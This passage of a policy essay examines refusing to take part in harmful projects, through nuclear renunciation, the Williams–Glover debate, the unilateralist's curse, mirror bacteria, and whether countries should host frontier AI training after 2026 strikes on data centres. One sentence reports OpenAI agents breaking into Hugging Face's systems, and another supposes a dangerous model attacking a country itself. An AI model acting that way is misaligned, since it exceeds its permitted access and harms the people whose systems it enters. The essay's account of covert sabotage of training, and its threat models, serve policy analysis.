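Success also depends on what the government wanted. Nixon failed if he wanted to stop the Soviet programme, but he largely succeeded, despite Soviet cheating, if he wanted to give up a weapon the United States would never use and stop encouraging imitators. Undén got much less from the nuclear powers in return for Sweden's restraint than he asked for, but Sweden still avoided the expense and danger he associated with having its own bomb.

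A state that gives up nuclear weapons has some insurance if it keeps part of the capability to build them. Sweden kept its scientists and reactors, and South Africa still has its uranium, so either could start again if its situation became much worse, although Wennstrom admits that Sweden would first need an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Ukraine had less to fall back on once its warheads were gone. In a tenser region, keeping that capability can be dangerous because a rival may attack before it knows whether the refusal is sincere, as Israel did when it bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor.

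## Refusing to be the source of harm when others may do it instead

In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a young chemist called George who can't find work. George has poor health and small children, and the strain of his wife's job is harming the family. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory researching chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the post will go to a rival with no scruples who will push the work along faster.

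George relies on the source argument because he doesn't want to help make weapons that may kill people. The older chemist replies with the strongest objection to it, replacement. If somebody else will supply the capability anyway, refusing seems to save nobody. In George's case, refusing may even lead to more deaths, because the rival is keener to do the work.

Williams told the story in his half of Smart and Williams (1973), *Utilitarianism for and against*, to attack utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever produces the most welfare overall. It is the best-known kind of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Utilitarianism implies that George should obviously take the job, and Williams expected many readers to doubt that this was right.

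### What else a refusal changes

Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, examined the older chemist's reasoning in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", later published in Polish as Glover (2003), *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*. His example is a scientist who admits that the world would be better without his research on chemical and biological weapons, but says, truthfully, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover points out that a hired killer or a gas-chamber guard could offer the same excuse, since somebody will always take such a job. Few people would accept the excuse from them, but Glover thinks it is very hard to refute for anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences.

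A common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover rejects it, following the philosopher David Lyons. He argues that a full description of the scientist's choice includes that an equally qualified person would take the job if he refused. If everyone in exactly that position took the job, the result would be no worse than if he alone did. Leaving out what other people will do can be disastrous. Glover imagines a state in a balance of terror that disarms because the world would be better if every state did. If it is the only one to disarm, its rivals may destroy it.

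Glover himself still judges the choice by its consequences, but he considers more of them. A scientist who turns down the job can look for useful research instead, while the person who takes it in his place probably wouldn't otherwise have chosen work for its social value. Refusing on principle slightly lowers the standing of weapons research among his colleagues and lets him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. He could do less harm than a zealous rival by taking the job and deliberately working slowly, but he would have to deceive his employer every day, and Glover doubts that people can confine such a habit to one part of their lives. One refusal can also make others more likely, which Glover compares to a run on a currency, where each seller makes others more likely to sell.

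He admits that these effects won't always justify refusing. For an obscure scientist with a large family and almost no chance of other work, they might favour taking the job, and George is nearly in that position. Smart and Williams includes a similar doubt about precedent, because George isn't prominent enough to set one and other chemists have probably made up their minds already. Both doubts depend on the refuser being unknown. Glover says it would be different for someone as famous as Bertrand Russell. A government or a leading AI company is more like Russell than George, since its rivals will notice what it does, whether or not they follow.

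### When refusing does more harm than going ahead

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would cause 100 units of harm by supplying some capability. If it refuses, there is a 90% chance that a rival will supply it, but later, and the delay would prevent 8 units of harm. A rival as careful as the company would therefore cause 92 units, which makes the expected harm after a refusal 90% of 92, or 82.8 units. Refusing averts 17.2 units on average.

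If the rival is less careful and would cause 120 units of harm without the delay, the delay reduces that to 112. Refusing then leaves 90% of 112, or 100.8 units, which is slightly more than the company would have caused by going ahead.

Write $H$ for the harm the refuser would have caused, $q$ for the chance of replacement, $R$ for the harm the rival would cause without any delay, and $D$ for the harm the delay prevents. Refusing reduces the expected harm when

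$$q(R - D) < H$$

| Chance of replacement | Rival's harm without delay | Harm the delay prevents | Expected harm after refusal | Effect of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 8 | 82.8 | Averts 17.2 |
| 90% | 120 | 8 | 100.8 | Adds 0.8 |
| 50% | 120 | 8 | 56.0 | Averts 44.0 |
| 90% | 120 | 30 | 81.0 | Averts 19.0 |
| 90% | 200 | 8 | 172.8 | Adds 72.8 |

Refusing can make things worse only if the rival would do more harm than the refuser. If the rival is equally careful, the total harm stays the same even when replacement is certain and immediate. So the older chemist's claim that the post will be filled anyway isn't enough to show that George should take it. His argument depends mostly on the claim that the rival is more zealous.

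A delay prevents harm because the capability does none in the meantime and people can use the time to prepare. If the company's 100 units of harm would build up evenly over 25 years, a two-year delay prevents 8. The careless rival would do its 120 units of harm faster, so the same delay would prevent 9.6. The expected harm from refusing would then be 99.4 units instead of 100.8, which is slightly below the company's 100 rather than slightly above it. When the result is this close, nobody's estimates are good enough to show whether refusing reduces harm. For AI models, the length of the delay is partly measurable, since rivals often release similar models within a known time.

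The formula assumes that the rival steps in only if the company steps out. George's laboratory has one vacancy, so someone else can take the job only if he refuses it. Two AI companies, however, can both release a model. If the rival would have released its model regardless, it isn't a replacement, and the company's refusal prevents whatever harm its own model would have added. That might be nearly all of the 100 units if each model would harm different people, or almost none if the danger comes from a secret that the rival's release would reveal anyway.

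The formula also leaves out the refuser's own losses and any good the capability would do, unless the units of harm already include them. The person who wants to go ahead usually supplies the numbers, and a company that stands to make money from a product has a motive to believe that its rivals are close behind and careless. Three companies may each go ahead only because each expects the other two to, in which case their own decisions are part of the reason for the 90%. A conditional commitment is meant to let each of them hold back without assuming that the others will.

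### Integrity and complicity

Williams thought the older chemist's reply had a flaw that counting more consequences would not reveal. Under consequentialism, people are as responsible for the harm they fail to prevent as for the harm they do, an idea he called negative responsibility. The rival's weapons research therefore counts as an outcome of George's refusal. Williams objected that this ignores the fact that the rival acts on his own intentions. If George takes the job to keep the rival out, he lets the rival's plans determine what he does with his life.

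George's opposition to these weapons is also one of the commitments that make him who he is. A utilitarian must weigh it as one man's preference among many and tell him to set it aside when acting against it would produce a better overall outcome. Williams thought that people who treat their moral feelings this way lose their integrity in the most literal sense, because they are cut off from their own convictions.

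An obvious objection is that George is keeping his hands clean at other people's expense. Williams raised it himself with a harsher case. Jim, a traveller in South America, comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one. Refusing looks squeamish, which Williams called a powerful charge. He replied that the charge treats Jim's horror as just an unpleasant experience, whereas Jim takes it as a sign that the act is wrong. The charge therefore persuades only someone who already thinks like a utilitarian.

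Glover found this reply limited. People often overrule a moral feeling without ceasing to be themselves. Someone revolted by animal experiments may decide, after thinking about the medical benefits, that the reaction was excessive. An atheist raised as a churchgoer may feel as guilty as a believer about staying in bed on Sunday. So the strength of a feeling doesn't show whether to trust it.

The complicity answer depends less on the refuser's feelings. On this view, people are responsible for their part in a wrong, whether or not it changes the result. A getaway driver is an accomplice to a robbery even if the gang had another driver waiting. By the same reasoning, a country that stores an ally's nuclear bombs is responsible for storing them even if a neighbour was ready to do it instead.

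Glover discussed a similar answer, which he named after the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn. In his Nobel lecture, Solzhenitsyn said that the lie might come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover made two main objections. First, when taking part would have better consequences, refusing keeps the refuser's hands clean but other people will probably suffer for it. Second, the principle assumes that doing harm is worse than knowingly allowing the same harm, which Glover doubted. He suggested that the principle attracts us because we admire those who live by it, although we can admire someone's character and still think their decision wrong.

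A person can take a position between Glover's and an absolute ban on taking part by counting harm they do themselves as worse, by some definite factor, than harm they fail to prevent. With the careless rival in the table, the company would cause 100 units of harm and refusing would leave 100.8, so it should refuse if it counts its own harm as even 1% worse. With the rival that would cause 200 units, it would have to count its own harm as about 1.7 times as bad. Jim would need a factor of more than twenty to justify letting all the captives die. Someone can therefore let integrity and complicity decide close cases without claiming that they always outweigh the consequences. People who think some acts are never permissible will reject the whole calculation, and Glover complains that they offer no clear way to decide which acts those are.

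Concerns about complicity apply to states and companies more easily than concerns about integrity. Laws already treat states and companies as capable of assisting a wrong, but it is much less clear that a government has personal convictions to protect. If its refusal makes the country less safe, the citizens bear the consequences, including those who disagreed.

### The unilateralist's curse

This section has so far assumed that the refuser knows the capability is harmful. People often disagree about that, and then the number of actors who could go ahead matters. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) described situations in which several people could each take some step alone, and each does so if they estimate that it will benefit the world. The most optimistic estimate then determines whether anyone acts. If the step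 is harmful, the chance that someone wrongly thinks it good rises with the number of people who could take it. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

In their model, $N$ people each estimate the true value $V^*$ of the step, with an independent random error. If $F$ gives the probability that an error falls below a certain size, then the chance that at least one of them acts is

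$$P = 1 - F(-V^*)^N$$

If a step is moderately harmful, with a value of −1, and people's estimates of that value have errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one person acting alone would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50% with four people, 82% with ten and 97% with twenty. The chance rises even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action.

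Each person can correct for this by treating the others' restraint as evidence. If several equally well-informed colleagues have decided not to publish something, a scientist who is about to publish it has probably overestimated the benefits. Bostrom and colleagues consider four people who can't consult one another, where the value of acting is equally likely to be positive or negative and has the same spread as the errors in their estimates. They calculate that each person should act only if their estimate is above about 1, instead of above 0. If the people can communicate, they can share their evidence or take a vote. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different sources. They resumed it under guidelines worked out at a conference in Asilomar, California, the following February.

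This gives a company a reason to hold back even when it believes its product is beneficial, a reason neither George nor Glover's scientist had. But it has little bearing once a rival has decided to go ahead, because the others' restraint no longer keeps the capability out of the world. They can still learn from the rival's decision that capable actors disagree.

Several conditions have to hold. The actors must be trying to serve the common good, so that their inaction reflects a judgement about the world rather than, say, a lack of profit. Their errors must be at least partly independent, since ten laboratories that rely on the same adviser provide about one opinion between them. The effects must be much the same whoever acts, which isn't the case when one company is far more careful than another. The problem is worst when nobody can reverse the step. Bostrom and colleagues mention Thomas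 Austin, who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859 for hunting, which many others could have done but hadn't.

By the same reasoning, a refuser should sometimes give way. If a project needs everyone's consent, the most pessimistic participant decides whether it goes ahead, and useful projects will fail too often. A country that blocks a treaty by withholding its signature should therefore consider why every other government thinks the treaty is worth having. Self-exclusion usually avoids this problem, because one actor's refusal leaves the others free to act.

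Deferring to a vote also raises the question of who should vote. People who thought a technology dangerous may never have acquired the ability to build it, so a vote among those who could build it would leave out its earliest critics, whose judgement would be most useful. Bostrom and colleagues note this problem but do not resolve it.

The main objection is that much recognised progress came from people who defied the majority. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas concede this, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. In their 2013 draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, they also admitted that the principle seemed to require Galileo to obey the Church, and called this embarrassing. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the benefits of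 acting alone usually far exceed the costs, and that advocates of caution should name specific harms instead of appealing to a general rule. Bostrom and colleagues reply to the historical objection that past societies may have had too much conformity for other reasons, so that unilateral action happened to correct it, and that science now rewards originality.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), the philosopher Stuart Armstrong accepts the model but doubts that it matters everywhere, because institutions often catch an optimist's mistakes later. He argues that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because years of testing lie ahead. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and gives future AI as an example of all three. His view seems the better guide, since it ties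 deference to cases where a mistake would be hard to catch and undo.

### Mirror-image bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked their colleagues not to create mirror bacteria, which some of them had hoped to make. Many of life's molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) judged in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that creating one was at least a decade away and would need large investments.

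The scientists feared that the immune defences of people, animals and plants would largely fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and that few natural predators would keep them in check. They couldn't rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. Most had initially doubted the danger. They expected only modest benefits from creating the bacteria, because chemists can make mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines, without a living mirror organism.

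Some members of the group were giving up their own research goals. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that some had shared a $3 million grant from the US National Science Foundation in 2019 to design and build mirror cells. The biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay had hoped to help create mirror life. Adamala later wrote with John Glass that it wasn't worth the risk (Adamala and Glass, *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*).

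The paper also called for rules to bind others. It recommended that governments not permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, that funders refuse to pay for it, and that regulators consider controls on some of the technologies leading to it. It supported continued work on related mirror-image molecules and synthetic cells. It rejected building a version that could survive only in a laboratory, because others could repeat the work and leave out the safeguards. Going ahead carefully would thus make it easier for others to do the work carelessly, which the formula above doesn't account for. A similar worry about imitation was behind the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969.

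The replacement objection is weaker here than in George's case because no rival is ready to take over. The work is expensive and far from finished, so the withdrawal of several leading researchers could plausibly delay any successor by years. Refusing also gives up little when the benefits are small. The conditions for the unilateralist's curse are largely present too, since a single well-meaning laboratory could do irreversible damage. The objectors responded by pooling their evidence and inviting others to prove them wrong. Their group included people who had wanted the project to succeed, which eases the usual worry that only pessimists join.

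The call not to create mirror life has gained support but has not yet been tested, because nobody could have built a mirror bacterium by now. According to Think Global Health, researchers, funders and policymakers later signed a joint statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. The article also argues that "scientific self-restraint is not enough" without lasting policy, because once the technology exists it would be hard to stop a determined person from using it. If the estimated timetable is right, governments have perhaps a decade in which such rules would require almost nobody to give up a finished project.

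## Should a country host frontier AI training?

Governments have no such head start with frontier AI. Several are already competing to host the data centres where companies train it, and in 2026 armed forces in two wars attacked data centres. A country with spare land and electricity has to weigh the investment against the chance that the data centre will be attacked. It also has to consider the source argument, since a company could train a model on its territory and then do harm with it elsewhere.

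### Iranian attacks in the Gulf

Early on 1 March 2026, just after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone hit close to an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS, which rents out computing power over the internet, reported structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from firefighting, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026).

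Cloud companies group their buildings into separate "availability zones" so that customers can keep copies in more than one in case a building fails. This protection failed in Bahrain when a second zone went down in April. By mid-September AWS still could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of its three UAE zones (Khaleej Times, *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain*, 2026). Most of the Bahrain customers had followed AWS's advice to move their work elsewhere after the first Iranian strike, but *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some of the remaining data is permanently lost.

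At first it was unclear whether Iran had aimed at AWS (Tom's Hardware, *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war*, 2026). Iranian state media then claimed that the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force, had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations (Brookings, *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, 2026). On 11 March a news agency close to the Guard published a list of "Iran's new targets", which included offices and infrastructure of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (The New Republic, *Iran to Target Tech Companies Like Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*).

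The Guard gave a more specific motive at the start of April. Ada Derana's *Iran threatens to target American tech firms if more leaders are killed* (2026) reported that the Guard accused American technology and AI companies of helping to find and track the Iranian leaders whom the United States and Israel were killing, and promised to destroy company sites in return. The longer list in NewsX's *Google, Apple, Microsoft Under Iran’s Threat* includes the Emirati company G42.

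G42 is building Stargate UAE, a $30 billion data centre in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI and other American companies. It is the first phase of the UAE's largest AI project, which G42 leads. On 3 April Iran's Revolutionary Guard released a video that showed the site from above and threatened to destroy it if the United States attacked Iranian power plants (IBTimes UK, *Iran Threatens OpenAI's Stargate AI Data Centre in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). A ceasefire followed that month. On 30 November Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, renewed the threat against American data centres under construction in the region, should the United States resume its strikes. He predicted a crash worse than that of 1929 (Hürriyet Daily News, *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East*) and called these sites "the heart of the U.S. economy" (Cook, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*,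 2026).

These events only partly support the argument that hosting AI training makes a country a target. Iran did threaten Stargate UAE because of who was building it. But Iran was already firing missiles and drones at Gulf states because they hosted American forces, and Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, one of the places it attacked. If the UAE had turned away every American data centre, Iran would probably still have attacked other targets there.

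### Russian and Ukrainian attacks

Russia struck Ukrainian data centres and telephone networks in September. It had hit at least six data centres before Ukraine retaliated, according to Infobae's *Ucrania golpeó tres centros de datos de Yandex y desató apagones digitales* (2026), and one bombardment cut off about 100,000 households around Kyiv. On 8, 9 and 11 October Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine and a large cloud business. They struck a Sberbank data and AI centre on 14 October and a site serving the social network VKontakte on 18 October, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Ukraine tấn công các trung tâm dữ liệu Nga* (2026). President Volodymyr Zelensky called the second Yandex strike "our tit-for-tat response", according to *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026).

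These attacks came closer to AI training than the Iranian ones. Two of the three supercomputers on which Yandex trains its language models were at the first site, and the other was at the third. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) reports computing specialists' view that soot, drawn in by cooling systems that use outside air, had probably damaged all three, and that replacing the chips could take years. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) reports Yandex's later statement that all three were unharmed, that it had moved them to safer places, and that they would go on training models. Yandex had a reason to play down any damage, because it had customers and shareholders to reassure. Even by its own account, the machines were still offline on 26 October, more than two weeks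 after the first strike.

The sites that Ukraine hit held about 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity, according to Kurir's *PUTINOV VELIKI PLAN DOŽIVEO TEŽAK UDARAC!*. Yandex could not recover 2.84% of the affected customer data, all of it from customers who had kept no backup (TechRadar, *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*, 2026). Russia was already short of chips and electricity for AI before the strikes (The Moscow Times, *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes*, 2026), so it is hard to say how much of its later lag they caused.

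None of these strikes was an attack on frontier training. Yandex's supercomputers use Nvidia A100 chips, a design from 2020. The data centre at Vladimir, where the third machine stood, draws roughly 40 to 50 megawatts, according to The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*. Stargate UAE would draw 1,000 megawatts, or 20 to 25 times as much. The attackers said they were retaliating or trying to harm the enemy's economy or armed forces, and neither government claimed to be stopping an AI model it feared. The strikes show that data centres are easy to damage and that governments at war consider them worth hitting. They are much weaker evidence of whether a rival would attack a frontier training project in peacetime to keep it from succeeding.

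### When a data centre is a lawful target

In war, an attacker may aim only at military objectives. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets two conditions for a building to count as a military objective. Its nature, location, purpose or use must "make an effective contribution to military action", and destroying it must bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment. Iran and the United States never ratified the protocol, but most governments and lawyers regard the definition as binding on everyone.

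A data centre that runs an air force's targeting software during a war would probably meet both conditions, while one that handles only card payments would not. Cloud sites are harder to classify because one building can do both jobs. Military use can make the whole building a lawful target, but the attacker must still hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. Lawyers disagree about how much indirect harm to count, such as a hospital losing its records.

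By this test, Iran's claim about the Bahrain site was the right sort of reason, if it was true of that building. The 3 April threat failed the test because it covered any similar company in the region with American shareholders, and the owners' nationality doesn't make a building a military objective. The United States takes a wider view than most governments and counts some economic assets that sustain an enemy's war effort as military objectives, which slightly weakens its legal answer to a threat like Rezaei's. The protocol also forbids reprisals against civilian property, and Russia and Ukraine are both parties, so "tit-for-tat" can't justify a strike by itself. Ukrainian analysts offer a better justification, arguing that the attacks weaken the digital systems Russia uses to command its forces.

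A host country can make attacks on its civilian data centers harder to justify legally by keeping military work out of them. Emirati officials are considering putting the most sensitive data, such as the armed forces', inside mountains, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Their purpose is physical protection, but the move would also separate military data from civilian sites.

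The law is simpler in peacetime. The United Nations Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and training an AI model is not an armed attack. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 raid on the Osiraq reactor, but only after the reactor had been destroyed.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Some strategists think that rivals will threaten such attacks anyway and that the threat could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers in the Cold War. Their argument has five steps:

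1. A state that built AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks could gain lasting dominance over every other state. If it lost control of the system instead, the others would be in danger too.
2. Its rivals would therefore lose either way by waiting, and would rather disable the project before it succeeds.
3. They have the means. They could spy on the developers, then secretly corrupt the training data or make the chips fail more often, then openly attack the cooling or the power supply by computer, and finally bomb the site.
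4. The builder can't reliably prevent this. Nothing stops a hypersonic missile from hitting a building above ground, and burying a huge data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and push total spending into the hundreds of billions of dollars.
5. Since every government can work this out, none makes an open bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the AI superpowers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they want governments to agree what each level of sabotage means, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They recommend building data centres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos. They also want inspections that let rivals distinguish dangerous projects from data centres used only to answer customers' questions.

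The argument is weakest on detection. Seismometers can pick up a nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away, but an AI project that is about to overtake its rivals may look like any other data centre. A government that can't recognise such a project in time will either strike too late or strike harmless ones.

Governments would also need to agree on when AI development becomes dangerous, and there is no natural threshold. Developers already use their models to write software, and each model may help somewhat more with building the next. A rival could reasonably see any point in this process, or none, as the start of a bid for dominance.

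Deterrence also depends on what the other side stands to lose. Sabotage threatens a building and some months of work, whereas mutual assured destruction threatened the attacker's cities. A government that believed it was close to permanent dominance might risk sabotage several times over. Bombing can also strengthen the target's resolve. After Israel destroyed the Osiraq reactor, Iraq started a larger and more secret nuclear weapons programme.

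Hendrycks and colleagues note that AI training is so unpredictable that engineers may mistake covert sabotage for an ordinary fault. That makes the sabotage safer for the saboteur, but a government that blames its own software will not recognize it as a warning and will start again.

Defenders of the proposal can answer some of these objections. A threat needn't be certain to make a government cautious, and inspections would help with detection if rivals allowed them. But fear of retaliation also restrains the attacker, since bombing a nuclear power's data centre would risk nuclear war. The proposal seems more convincing as a description of a danger than as a plan for stability. That danger is enough to concern a possible host, because a rival that misjudges a project can still destroy it.

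### What the threat means for a host

Suppose an American company trains its most advanced model in a small allied country. The location hardly matters for spying and most cyberattacks, because a rival can hack the company from anywhere, but it matters a great deal for a military attack. A missile fired at the host country, unlike one fired at Texas, would not hit the territory of a nuclear power, and the United States might hesitate over how to respond. If a rival ever decided to use force, the site abroad would probably be the easiest one to hit.

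The host would also bear this risk without controlling its cause. The company and its government would decide whether the computers trained an ordinary product or something a rival might see as a bid for dominance, and the host might not know which. People living nearby would suffer too, as they did when the October strike on Vladimir damaged electrical substations and cut power to parts of the city.

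The answer for a frontier training site differs from the answer for an ordinary cloud site because a training site can raise a country's risk of attack. In an invented example, a country has a 2% chance each year of being drawn into a regional war in which the enemy is sure to bomb something on its territory. An ordinary cloud site gives the enemy another possible target but leaves the yearly risk of attack at 2%. If the country hosts a frontier training project, there is also a 10% chance each year that a distant rival comes to fear the project, and a 10% chance that the rival then goes beyond hacking and bombs it. That adds 1 percentage point (10% of 10%), raising the yearly risk to about 3%.

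Refusing the cloud site would not make this country safer overall, but refusing the training project would remove the entire extra 1% risk, because the rival had no other reason to attack. The 1% depends on guesses. If a rival bombed in one case out of a hundred instead of one in ten, the extra risk would fall to 0.1%, which many governments would accept for a $30 billion investment.

The break-even calculation for hosted warheads compared a higher chance of being struck with a lower chance of war. A training site does much less to lower the chance of war, because it can't be used to retaliate. It might give Washington a stronger reason to defend the host. Brookings lists such additional American commitments as a drawback for the United States, but a small host country may well see them as a benefit. However, the UAE already had American troops on its soil, and Iran attacked it partly for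 that reason.

### Warheads and computing compared

A bomb stored in Belgium can reach a Russian target sooner than one stored in Nebraska, and storing it in Belgium shows Moscow that the United States has committed itself there. Where a company trains a model matters much less, because the finished weights are a file that the company can copy to another continent and run there without users noticing. Distance adds some delay to a model's answers, so companies have a reason to run models near their customers, but Brookings notes that training depends far less on location.

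If one country refuses to host a frontier training run, another will very likely host it instead. A company turned away by Norway could go to Sweden or Canada and produce the same model, perhaps a little later. Norwegians would then have avoided taking part, but their refusal would not have prevented any of the harm. Refusals by many suitable hosts at once could slow training, though, because large amounts of electricity are hard to find quickly.

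Copying also limits what an attack can achieve. A destroyed warhead is gone for good, but engineers save a model's unfinished weights at intervals during training, and if they keep a copy in another country they can resume on other chips. An attack would then destroy chips and delay training, but it would do little once the model is finished and stored elsewhere. A rival that wants to prevent a model therefore has reason to strike early, as Israel did with Osiraq. The danger to the host should be greatest between construction and the end of training, though some remains afterwards because running many copies of a model also takes a lot of chips.

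Nuclear bombs have no civilian use, so Denmark gave up no civilian services when it refused them. Large data centres also handle everyday work such as hospital records and bank payments, and a country that turned them all away would feel the loss daily. The same chips can train a frontier model one month and serve office workers the next. A country that wanted to exclude only frontier training would therefore need a rule about how the chips are used, which outsiders can check less easily than the presence of a bomb.

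Hosting computers gives a government some power over them. It can order foreign companies on its territory to hand over data or change how they operate, whereas Washington keeps control of the nuclear bombs it stations in Europe. A country that refuses to host gives up the leverage that Brookings warns host states may gain over the United States in a dispute, since moving a data centre is slow and expensive.

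### Exposure that refusal leaves in place

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so over the internet. A dangerous model can attack a country the same way even if that country never hosted training, whether a government, a criminal or the model itself is behind the attack. Refusing to host training, like Norway's rule on warheads, removes a possible target from the country's territory but does not protect it from weapons or models based elsewhere.

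A country that refuses to host data centres can still suffer when they are attacked abroad. When Ukraine hit Yandex, services also failed in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia, because people there relied on computers in Russia. A country that depends on foreign AI also risks having a foreign government cut off its supply, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026. A hospital or ministry that had built its work around one of the withdrawn models would have had to find a substitute at once.

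Hosting a foreign company's machines doesn't remove this dependence. According to The Straits Times, the UAE had to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for Nvidia's chips. The buildings will be on its territory, but the chip designs and the permission to buy replacements come from the United States. Russia insisted on its own infrastructure but still trained its models on American chips, which it now struggles to replace.

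Keeping all data and models at home is also risky in wartime. Laws requiring companies to store data inside a country can prevent them from recovering it when the buildings that hold it are hit (Mint, 2026). Russia has such laws. Ukraine relies heavily on servers abroad, and AWS alone holds more than 15 petabytes for over 60 Ukrainian government bodies, according to Infobae. A country that expects to be attacked may be safest keeping copies of its data and models in several friendly countries, but this works only if those countries agree to host them.

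### Why governments restrict data centres

Many governments turn data centres away, mostly because of their effect on people nearby. CNA (2026) attributes the restrictions to electricity costs, strained water supplies, scarce land and the burden on local communities. The table shows the examples it gives from July 2026.

| Place | Restriction | Stated concern or trigger |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | No new discretionary permits for a year for data centres of 50 megawatts or more | Officials are writing environmental standards |
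| Maine | Legislature passed an 18-month freeze above 20 megawatts, which the governor vetoed | She supported a freeze but wanted to exempt one project |
| Monterey Park, California | Permanent ban, by public vote | Opposition to a planned facility |
| Amsterdam | One-year freeze in 2019, then a bar on new or larger sites until at least 2030 | Part of the wider concern over power, land and water |
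| Dublin | Grid operator effectively blocked new connections from 2021 to December 2025 | Strain on the grid |

The Dutch government has confined the largest data centres to two locations since 2022. Microsoft won approval for a project in January 2026 by splitting it into three towers, each below the size limit. Ireland ended its block on new data centres on condition that they generate power on site. These rules address problems that data centres cause and can end when those problems are solved, as Ireland's did. A policy meant to avoid attack would have to last as long as the threat remained.

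None of these governments cited fear of attack, so none of the restrictions counts as self-exclusion in the sense that Norway's nuclear policy does. CNA's list covers only prominent cases, so some government may have quietly declined a training project for its own safety, but no such case has been established, as some have for nuclear weapons.

If any country gave up hosting frontier AI training for fear of attack, it would probably be the UAE, since Iran hit data centres there and then threatened its largest AI project by name. The UAE chose instead to keep the project and protect it. Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the government was revising the design of its five-gigawatt campus, The Straits Times reported. Most of it would probably become a network of sites around the country, some underground, with drone and missile interceptors. G42 said work was going ahead as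 planned. Dispersal may protect the machines but expose more towns to attack, as with warheads. These measures are suited to defending against an enemy with cheap drones. A major power worried about AI dominance might find a buried and heavily defended training site more alarming, and Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to build such sites.

### Pressure to build, and to build in America

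Some governments have strong reasons to want data centres. The UAE hopes AI will replace some of its income from oil. President Vladimir Putin has put AI at the centre of his plans for economic growth and wants Russia to own the infrastructure. The Gulf states can offer cheap energy, quick permits and investment funds large enough to buy stakes in the companies they host. A government that refuses out of caution may lose the data centres and their economic benefits to a neighbour.

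The United States encouraged some of these projects until recently, but is now trying to discourage American companies from building AI data centres abroad. In May 2025 President Donald Trump announced agreements to build frontier data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. On 20 November 2026 he told reporters that American companies that built AI data centres abroad would pay "a tremendous tax", according to WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*. He wanted the economic benefits at home. He also argued that China would take over the foreign sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers*. Chinese AI companies already use data centres outside China to access chips that the United States won't let them import.

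The plan may well come to nothing. Trump said he hadn't yet told his own staff. Only Congress can impose a tax, and his party has just lost both houses. He wants data centres built at home, but American voters favoured limits on them in 53 of 54 local ballot measures, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026). Each project a town rejects gives the company behind it another reason to build abroad.

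If Washington kept frontier training at home, most countries would have no American offer to refuse, so not hosting would no longer be their choice. They would avoid becoming a target, but they would also depend more heavily on models that the United States could withdraw, and some might turn to Chinese companies instead.

### Refusing training while hosting other computing

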